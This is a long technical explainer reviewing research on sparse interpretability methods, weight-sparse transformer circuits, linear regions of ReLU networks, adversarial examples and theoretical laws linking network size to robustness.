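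In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features, so candidate features can't be checked against them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model whose true features are known. They trained it on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. The resulting neurons were easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron, with 86.6% accuracy for the sparse model and 60.5% for the ordinary one.

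They then tested whether the two methods could recover these neurons. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct K, which researchers studying an ordinary model would not know. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.709 (about 45 degrees) for the transcoder and 0.465 (about 62 degrees) for the sparse autoencoder. Yet the autoencoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of only 0.038, so features far from the true ones can still produce a close reconstruction.

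Transcoders can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features span several layers, are a common tool for tracing how a language model reaches an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy logic problem with a known solution. It finds that they can produce the same output while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which leaves the intermediate steps out of the explanation.

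The extra network may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the neurons in the blocks between a language model's attention layers form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Using these neurons avoids the risk that a separately trained network introduces features the model doesn't have, though each neuron may still have several meanings.

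### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Even when features are readable, the connections between them can be too numerous to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI addressed this by training transformers to have few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

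They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do the task alone. They removed nodes (neurons and other single channels) by fixing each one at its average activity. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured its size by counting its edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

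A circuit with only 12 nodes and 9 edges determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer contains one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. As they expected, the complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the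 small size of the circuits, because they used the explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had built into the tasks. However, they analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

The main criticism is that searching for a circuit by removing nodes can create a mechanism that the full model does not use. Jacob Drori repeated the work on English text in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

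Drori found the same problem in a realistic task. The model was given sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. In the sentences used for the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

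Drori blames the search, not sparse training, and the experiments support this. Unlike the original experiments, they set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that they may be less faithful. Using averages would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. Drori's objection doesn't undermine the bracket result, which Gao and colleagues checked on the complete model, but it weakens the 16-fold figure as a measure of interpretability, since a small circuit is useful only if it describes what the model does.

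One way to avoid the search is to examine the weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between them. Changing the quotation-mark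 signal in a sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model was more likely to predict, though they describe these results as preliminary.

The size limit has changed little since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes it as difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would be harder to overcome.

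## Do many linear pieces protect a network against small input changes?

On each of its linear pieces, a ReLU network is a linear classifier, so the margin and the coefficients determine the smallest input change that flips its decision. This calculation holds only within the piece, so the size of the piece also matters. The total number of pieces does not enter the calculation.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

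Suppose the decision depends on whether the score is above or below zero. On the piece that contains the input x, the score is w·x + b, where w is the list of coefficients, b is the constant, and w·x means multiplying each input by its coefficient and adding the results. A change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, and the decision flips when this cancels the margin m. The size of the smallest such change depends on how one measures size:

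- In ordinary Euclidean distance, the most efficient change points straight along w. The smallest one that flips the decision has length m/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.
- If each input may move by up to the same amount ε, the most efficient change moves every input by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its coefficient. The score then changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, ignoring their signs. The decision flips when ε reaches m/‖w‖₁.

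A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 inputs because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose these values range from 0 to 1, every coefficient is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 1. Then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, so changing each input by 1/30.72, or about 0.033, is enough to flip the decision. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this change is about 8 steps.

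The signs of the changes are essential. If each input moved up or down by 0.033 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically change by only about 0.018. Changing only one input would not work either, because it would have to move by 100.

Both formulas hold only while the altered input stays in the same piece. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, calculate the distance to the edge in the same way, dividing the size of each hidden unit's sum by the size of its gradient and taking the smallest result. They then prove two statements:

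- If the flip point given by the formula is nearer than the edge, its distance is exact, and no smaller change anywhere can flip the decision.
- If the edge is nearer, the distance to the edge is a guarantee. No smaller change can flip the decision, but the smallest change that does may be larger.

With more than two classes, the calculation compares the predicted class with every other class, using the differences between their scores and between their coefficients.

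The six-unit network illustrates both cases. At the input (0, 1), its formula is 2.946x₂ − 1.2 and its output is 1.746. The nearest edge, where B2 or B3 switches off, is 0.481 away. If the decision changes when the output crosses 1, the margin is 0.746 and the distance is 0.746/2.946 = 0.253. This distance is exact because it is less than 0.481. If the decision changes at 0.2 instead, the formula gives 0.525, which is beyond the edge, so the guarantee is only 0.481. The true distance is 0.547 because the output falls less steeply on the kite-shaped piece below.

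With more pieces, inputs are usually closer to an edge, which weakens guarantees of this kind. Croce and colleagues found that the pieces of normally trained networks are too small for any meaningful guarantee, so they trained networks to have larger ones. But a network with weak guarantees is not necessarily fragile. If a new boundary divides a piece into two with almost identical formulas, the function hardly changes, yet the guarantee for an input next to the boundary shrinks to nearly nothing.

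### The linear account of adversarial examples

When researchers first found adversarial examples in neural networks, some suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear, with outputs that bent sharply in unexpected places. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they were too linear. If a linear model has n inputs and its coefficients have an average size of a, changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by

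ε × a × n.

Tiny changes to thousands of inputs can add up to a large change in the score. In the photograph example, they add up to 0.033 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 1.

They used this idea to build an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each component of the input by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The attack takes a single step and treats the network as linear around the original input.

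| Model | Images | ε | Error on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

The logistic regression got only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s wrong. Some of these changes are visible. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, though Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits easily. On ImageNet photographs, an ε of only 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

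The first two models each have one linear piece, so a function does not need many pieces to be fragile. For the maxout networks, the results show that the gradient at the original image is a good guide to how to change the image. They do not show that the network is linear all the way to the altered image, since a one-step attack can also succeed on a nonlinear function if the output keeps changing in roughly the right direction.

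Having more inputs does not always make a classifier more sensitive to small changes, because the margin can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose someone doubles the resolution of an image by replacing each pixel with four copies, and the classifier uses the old coefficient for every copy. The sum of the coefficients' sizes becomes four times as large, and so does the score, apart from its constant term. If the constant is also multiplied by four, the change needed per input to change the classification stays the same. Many inputs are therefore a problem only when the sum of the coefficients' sizes is large compared with the margin.

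Goodfellow and colleagues also explain that a linear model cannot be flat around each training example and still give different examples different scores. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can, because its extra pieces let it be flat near the examples and change in between. Ordinary training does not require such a function, so the researchers added altered images to the training set. This reduced a maxout network's error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

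### From an image to its adversarial version

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their program, ExactLine, finds every linear piece along a straight line between two inputs. They ran it on lines from test images to versions of the same images altered by the fast gradient sign method and, for comparison, on equally long lines in random directions.

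The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many boundaries, significantly more than a random line did, so the two images were not on the same piece. This alone might not matter, since neighbouring pieces can have nearly equal slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on all the pieces along the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that the basic assumption of the linear account is false, and they note that Tanay and Griffin had disputed its theory in 2016.

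The results refute the claim that the network is one linear formula, or nearly so, between the two images. They are weaker evidence against the idea that many small changes add up, because the 250% figure covers changes in all the coefficients, while the attack depends only on the slope in the direction it moves. In the photograph example, suppose we add to the 3,072 coefficients a random list of numbers whose Euclidean size is 2.5 times that of the original list. Most of its effect cancels along the direction of the attack, so the slope in that direction typically changes by less than 5%. A real network's coefficients need not change at random, so this example doesn't show that the attack works by adding up small changes. Measuring each piece's slope along the line between the images would settle the question.

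Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined networks trained to resist attacks. One training method uses adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps instead of a single large one. Another, DiffAI, calculates limits on how far the output can vary over a region of inputs and trains the network to narrow them. These networks, especially the DiffAI ones, had up to five times fewer pieces than normally trained networks along the same lines through input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network more robust, robustness training removes pieces as a side effect, or something else causes both.

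### Number of pieces and steepness

The first of these explanations cannot hold in general, because a function's steepness can vary independently of its number of pieces. For example, a zigzag function of one input between 0 and 1 can rise and fall between 0 and a height h in k linear pieces of equal width. Each piece is 1/k wide, so its slope is either h × k or −h × k.

| Height | Slope with 2 pieces | Slope with 100 pieces |
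|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 |

The zigzag with 100 pieces and a height of 0.001 is a twentieth as steep as the one with 2 pieces and a height of 1, despite having 50 times as many pieces. Its output also never changes by more than 0.001, however far the input moves. A classifier that added 0.5 to this output and changed its decision at zero would make the same decision for every input between 0 and 1.

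If the zigzag's height is fixed, adding pieces makes it steeper. Ten of Montúfar and colleagues' folding layers produce a slope of 1,024. But trained networks don't necessarily use their pieces this way. The widest networks that Gamba and colleagues tested had the most pieces but bent less than the medium-width ones.

### How pieces move during training

The position of the pieces may matter more than their number. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked how densely the pieces lie around the data during training. In grokking, a network begins to do well on test examples long after it has fitted the training examples, and they found a similar delay in robustness. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training began to resist PGD attacks only after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy on attacked images was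 almost as high as on ordinary ones.

Because exact counting is impractical here, they used an approximation:

1. Choose 25 random directions from the input, all at right angles to one another.
2. Mark two points in each direction, one on either side of the input and a short distance away (0.005 in most experiments).
3. Run all 50 points through the network and, in each layer, count the units whose sum is positive at some points and negative at others.

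When a unit changes sign between the points, its boundary passes between them. The count is less reliable in deep layers because earlier layers distort the neighbourhood, but the distortion was small at short distances. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, the counts followed a similar trend to exact counts from SplineCam.

Humayun and colleagues describe three phases in the density around the data. It usually falls at first, then rises, generally until the network fits the training set, and finally falls again while robustness improves. In the last phase, the density also fell around random points, so the boundaries had not just moved from the training images to arbitrary places. Drawing the pieces on flat slices through three MNIST images showed that they had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

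Late in training, one network had 123,156 and 88,362 linear pieces in two areas near the decision boundary, and 33,273 and 32,018 in two areas of the same size farther away. The areas farther away still had many pieces, but only about a third as many as those near the boundary.

This arrangement makes sense for a classifier, whose score can stay nearly constant within a class but has to change between classes. It does not guarantee robustness, because the boundaries between pieces can move towards the decision boundary without making the decision more stable. For example, f(x) = x changes its decision at zero, and so does the function g(x) that equals −1 for x below −0.1, 10x between −0.1 and 0.1, and 1 above that. At x = 1, f has a slope of 1, while g is flat and its nearest bend is 0.9 away. But f and g make the same decision for every input, so an adversary has to move the input equally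 far to flip either one.

Flatness can also make a network look more robust than it is. PGD uses gradients to find adversarial examples, and in the second function the gradient at x = 1 is zero, so an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Humayun and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a network that showed delayed generalisation with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack also rose late in training, which suggests that at least some of the improvement in robustness was real.

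The effect depends heavily on how the network is built and trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sum using averages over a batch of training examples, removed or greatly delayed the gain in robustness. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation pulling the boundaries towards the training data. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, the density around test images kept rising. Since they describe batch normalisation as nearly universal in high-performing networks, the late gain may be uncommon in practice. They have no theory of why the boundaries first gather around the data and later move away.

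### Local complexity and average slope

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, worked out part of the missing theory. Their measure, local complexity, is the average density of boundaries between pieces around the data. They define it in three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every hidden unit's bias, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact position of any one boundary.
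2. Draw a small ball around an input, find the average amount of boundary inside it, and divide by the ball's volume. The density at that input is the limit of this ratio as the ball shrinks.
3. Average the density over the data.

With one input, this is the number of bends per unit of length. With two, it is the length of boundary per unit of area.

They also derive a formula that makes local complexity practical to estimate. Let zᵢ(x) be the sum entering unit i before its bias, and let ρᵢ be the bell curve that describes the unit's randomly shifted switching point. Then

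local complexity ≈ the sum over units of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ × ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)).

A unit contributes most when it is close to switching and its sum changes steeply with the input. Units that cannot affect the output, because a later layer is entirely off, contribute nothing.

Patel and Montúfar compare this with the total variation, which they define as the average steepness of the network's output over the data. Their theorem can be written as

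total variation ≤ C/(L × c) × (local complexity + correction terms).

L is the number of layers, and c is a constant that depends on the random shifts. C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that run from just after a layer to the output. If C and the correction terms stay moderate, a network with few boundaries near the data cannot be steep there on average.

The inequality does not hold in the other direction. A network may have many boundaries near the data and still be nearly flat, like the zigzag with 100 pieces and a slope of 0.1. Having many pieces near the data is therefore not evidence that a network is fragile.

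The conditions on C and the correction terms matter. Patel and Montúfar analyse a network with a single hidden unit, v × ReLU(wx − β). Its local complexity depends on w and β but not on v, while its slope when the unit is on is v × w. Making v a thousand times larger makes the function a thousand times steeper without adding a bend. The theorem still holds because C grows with v, but the change can't be detected from the density of the pieces alone.

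### From average slope to adversarial examples

For networks with one input, Patel and Montúfar also prove that low total variation can rule out nearby adversarial examples. If an input's margin is greater than γ, and p is the lowest density of the data within a distance ε of it, then there is no adversarial example within that distance when the total variation is at most p × γ. This is because flipping the decision would require the score to fall by more than γ within that distance, which would raise the total variation above p × γ.

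The 100-piece zigzag with 0.5 added meets this condition. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1. The total variation is 0.1, well below the margin of at least 0.5, so the theorem rules out adversarial examples anywhere in that range. The 2-piece zigzag of height 1 with 0.5 subtracted has a total variation of 2 and a margin of at most 0.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Moving the input just over 0.25 away from 0.5, where the zigzag peaks, flips the decision.

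This proof does not apply to images. With thousands of inputs, a function can fall steeply along a narrow path that hardly affects the average. An adversary can also move an image into a region where real images almost never occur. There, p is practically zero, so any useful network's total variation is too high for the proof to work.

Patel and Montúfar therefore tested the connection on a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. When the starting weights were twice as large as usual, the local complexity and the total variation both fell late in training, and accuracy on adversarial examples rose, as their explanation predicts. When the starting weights were the usual size, the local complexity again fell and robustness rose, but the total variation did not fall with them and rose sharply late in training. They traced this to growth in C, which is consistent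 with the theorem, but the improvement in robustness in this case could not have come from a lower average slope.

A growing margin is one possible explanation. Training often continues to increase a network's scores after it has fitted the data, which increases both slopes and margins. If the margins grow faster, flipping the decision takes a larger input change even though the function is steeper. On a single piece, robustness depends on the ratio of margin to slope, m/‖w‖, and neither local complexity nor total variation includes the margin.

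## Do more parameters make a network more robust?

A model with about as many parameters (weights and biases) as training examples can usually fit any labels. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy labels with a gently sloping function takes far more parameters, about as many as there are numbers in the whole training set. This law of robustness suggests a benefit of overparameterisation, but it only limits what small models can do and does not guarantee that training a large model will produce a robust one.

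### The law of robustness

Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the model has p parameters. The law makes three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Even the best possible prediction from the input has an average squared error of σ², which is greater than zero.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. If the constant is L, the probability that the output differs from its average by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this, as do Gaussian data, for which c = 1.

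If the model's average squared error on the training examples is at most σ² − ε, it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The inputs may also come from a mixture of several isoperimetric distributions.

The CIFAR-10 training set has n = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 inputs each, so nd is 153.6 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for models with different numbers of parameters p, when each image is scaled to a length of about 1.

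| Parameters | Smallest Lipschitz constant, roughly |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 11 million (about the size of ResNet18) | 3.7 |
| 153.6 million | 1 |

By this estimate, the law rules out a smooth fit until p reaches about 150 million. Beyond that, it adds no further constraint, because two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, and any function that equals 1 at one of them and −1 at the other must have a slope of at least 1.4.

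Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for data spread over a sphere. Their function stores every training example and puts a bump around each one, with a height set by the example's label. The function fits the training data perfectly and smoothly, but it is useless for prediction because a new point almost always falls outside every bump, where the output is zero.

### Why a small model cannot fit noise smoothly

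The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, with −1 and 1 equally likely:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Its average output is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. Suppose that label is 1.
2. By isoperimetry, the function equals 1 at a random input with probability at most 2exp(−d/(2cL²)). For d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, this is about 4 in 10 million.
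3. About half the examples have the label 1, and the function has to equal 1 at all of them. The probability of that is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
4. A model with p parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite number, about exp(p) if we ignore logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
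5. This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which means that L is at least √(nd/p).

The limit on parameter size matters in step 4, because without it a single parameter could index an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a specially designed activation function in which one adjustable parameter selects among 2^(2^d) functions. With high probability, one of these functions fits at least three quarters of the random labels and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the number of examples.

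Two-layer networks don't need this limit on the weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a network with k hidden units fitting n examples must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k), however large its weights. A smooth fit would then need about one unit per example, which is 50,000 units for CIFAR-10. With d input dimensions, about n/d units, or 16 for CIFAR-10, could be enough for a fit of any kind. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, up to a logarithmic factor.

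Another version of Shmalo's theorem replaces the number of units with the number of distinct boundaries at which the function bends, so units that switch in the same place count only once. Bends at different boundaries cannot cancel each other out, so each is at most 2L. A function with many linear pieces need not be steep, as the previous section showed, but a two-layer network with too few boundaries must be steep somewhere if it fits noisy labels.

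### What the law leaves out

The figure of 150 million is a rough scale, and the proven guarantee is much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the guarantee with explicit but unoptimised constants, including a factor of ε/512. Even for a model with 50,000 parameters that perfectly fits random labels of −1 and 1, this version guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.06.

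The number of parameters needed also depends on the amount of noise. A perfect fit has ε = σ², so the factor ε/σ equals σ, and the law no longer rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 once the network has σ² × nd parameters. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, σ² would be 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.078, and the figure for CIFAR-10 would fall to about 12 million.

The factor of d comes from isoperimetry, which real photographs may not satisfy. Wu, Huang and Zhang removed this assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). As Peter summarises their results, the bound becomes ε√(n/p) if the parameters are still limited in size, so it no longer rules out robustness in a network with about as many parameters as examples. If the parameters can be any size, the bound is ε × n^(1/d), which is 1.004ε for CIFAR-10.

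A large Lipschitz constant also describes only the steepest place in the domain. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. The paper considers a finite collection of classifiers, and the logarithm of the collection's size, p, plays the role of the number of parameters. If p is at least n and a classifier fits the noise, its average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With p = n and d = 3,072, that is about 2% of the length of an input.

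However, isoperimetry already limits this distance. If all the inputs come from a single isoperimetric distribution, a classifier with an average distance much greater than 1/√d must give nearly every input the same label. The result is more informative for data in several clusters, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to such data.

The law also applies to compressed networks. Bubeck and Sellke prove that if only s of a network's p parameters are non-zero, the bound depends on s and only logarithmically on p. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one (training the small one to imitate it) therefore cannot produce a much smoother fit than the small network's size allows.

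### Gradient training and non-robust solutions

Even when robust networks exist, gradient training may not find them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this for two-layer ReLU networks of any width in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). They assumed that the training examples have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, that the labels are −1 and 1, and that training uses gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) with a standard classification loss.

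Earlier work had shown that, under this kind of training, the weights keep growing after the network classifies every example correctly, but their proportions approach those of a stationary point of a minimisation problem. The problem is to make the sum of squared weights as small as possible while keeping every example's score at least 1 from zero on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues show that the network at every such stationary point is fragile.

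They illustrate the conflict with d examples, each pointing along a different axis, half labelled 1 and half labelled −1. Two networks, each with d hidden units, give every example a score exactly equal to its label. In both, the output weight of unit j is the label of example xⱼ. For d = 3,072, the networks compare as follows.

| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
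| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| Distance from an example to the nearest unit boundary | 27.7 | 0 |
| Change that flips the decision | At least 27.7 | 2.8 is enough |

In the robust network, the negative biases keep every unit off except the one for the current example. No change smaller than √d/2 can switch on another unit. Removing the biases in the second network saves weight but leaves each example on the boundaries of the other 3,071 units. A small step can then switch on all 1,536 units of the opposite class at once, and their very small contributions together reverse the decision.

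In the general theorem, the harmful change has size of order √(d/m), where m is the number of examples and each class has a fixed share of them. Fooling a robust network with one unit per example takes a change of order √d. The same direction works for the whole training set. It is the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, and each example is moved along it against its own label. Since this direction depends only on the data, it also works on every network that such training could reach. Similarly, some real attacks use one change to fool a network on many images, and some transfer between networks.

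The theorem applies only to small training sets, with at most order d examples, and to robustness on those same examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data in k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. The training set can be very large, but it must contain enough examples to cover every cluster. The trained network then classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a single change of order √(d/k) flips almost all of them. A robust network with k units also exists for this data, and flipping its classifications requires a change of order √d.

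Frei and colleagues explain the difference with a linear classifier that adds up evidence from every cluster. Suppose there are 3,072 input dimensions and 48 clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other. At the centre of a cluster, a change of √(3,072/48) = 8 brings the linear classifier's score to zero. The robust network responds to only one cluster at a time, and it takes a change of 27.7 to bring its score to zero. Trained ReLU networks are not linear, but Frei and colleagues prove that they remain sensitive to the directions of all the cluster centres in much the same way.

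These results hold for every width, so adding units would not help. They apply only to two-layer networks trained without a penalty for fragility, and the theory in both papers describes the end of a very long training run. The clustered data are also easy, since a linear classifier can separate the classes. The theorems refute the idea that training will find a robust solution simply because the network is large enough to contain one, but they do not show that every large network is fragile.

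Robustness also depends on the type of model. Peter describes 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. Random-features models, in which the hidden weights stay random, were not robust at any size. Neural-tangent-kernel models approximate training by small changes around the starting weights. Those with an activation function symmetric about zero became robust at about the size the law requires.

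### How many parameters does robust memorisation need?

The law requires a gentle slope everywhere, but a classifier only needs to give the right label near each example. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many parameters a ReLU network needs for this. They measure robustness by a ratio ρ, relative to half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. A network memorises the data with ratio ρ if it gives the correct label everywhere within ρ times that half-distance of each example. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary memorisation, and no continuous function can achieve ρ = 1.

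For N examples, they show that robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, up to logarithmic factors, when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d). Both then need about √N parameters, not counting those that connect to the inputs. That many parameters can store N labels only if each parameter has many digits. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs each, the limit on ρ is about 0.00000007, which is far too small to matter in practice.

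For larger ratios, Kim and colleagues construct a dataset on which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. With the same 50,000 examples and 3,072 inputs, that means 768 units for ρ = 0.5 and about 2,500 for ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, the first layer alone would have about 2.4 million weights. The best general construction uses about N × d² × ρ⁴ parameters, or 29 billion here, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hardest datasets could require any number between these two figures, so the theory does not yet give a usable size for a real network. It also proves only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

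### Random deep networks

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, analyse networks before training, when the weights are still random. For a wide enough network with L hidden layers and no biases, the Lipschitz constant is of order

√(d × ln(eL)),

where e is about 2.718. The width does not appear. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies the estimate by only 1.8.

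In these networks, the output is typically about as large as the length of the input. Dividing the size of the output by the Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness only to changes of about 1/√d of the input's length, or 2% for d = 3,072 inputs, and widening the network does not improve this guarantee. The proof requires a width of order dL⁶ln(eL), which for ten layers is far wider than any real network. With random biases, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant also grows slowly with width and faster with depth, while the lower bound stays the same.

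An earlier bound by the same group, based on counting activation patterns, grew exponentially with depth. The new result shows that random networks without biases are much less steep than that bound allowed. Training can change the slopes greatly, so these estimates describe only untrained networks.

### What happens when networks get larger

Vardi and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with between 100 and 8,000 hidden units on randomly labelled random points, using as many points as input dimensions. They measured how far they had to shift the points along the direction from their theorem to flip the network's prediction for every point near the margin. The distance was almost the same for every width.

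These widths lie on both sides of the size at which the law no longer rules out a smooth fit. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, nd is 1 million. A network with 100 units has about 100,000 parameters, and one with 8,000 units has about 8 million. The larger network had enough parameters for a robust solution, but ordinary training did not find one. The experiment measured only one direction, so it could have missed an effect of width on the smallest harmful change in any direction.

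Width seems to help on real images. Von Berg and colleagues report that the average distance to the decision boundary increased with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as did a related measure based on score margins. Test accuracy also increased with width, which makes it harder to identify the cause of these increases. These results are consistent with the earlier experiment, because random labels contain no pattern that a wider network could learn better.

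Adversarial training uses examples altered by an attack. A network that is correct only on the original examples does badly on the altered ones, so training favours robust solutions if the network is large enough to represent them.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with 2018 experiments in which Madry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST. Accuracy on attacked test images jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Other experiments that Bubeck and Sellke cite also found that size helps robustness more than it helps ordinary accuracy.

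The comparison with the law is loose, and Bubeck and Sellke call it "highly speculative". With d set to all 784 pixels, nd is 47 million, well above the parameter counts that worked. They argue that d should instead be a smaller effective dimension, because images of digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives between 0.9 million and 9 million parameters, a range so wide that many results would fit it. The experiments also measured accuracy on attacked test images, whereas the law concerns training error and the steepest slope.

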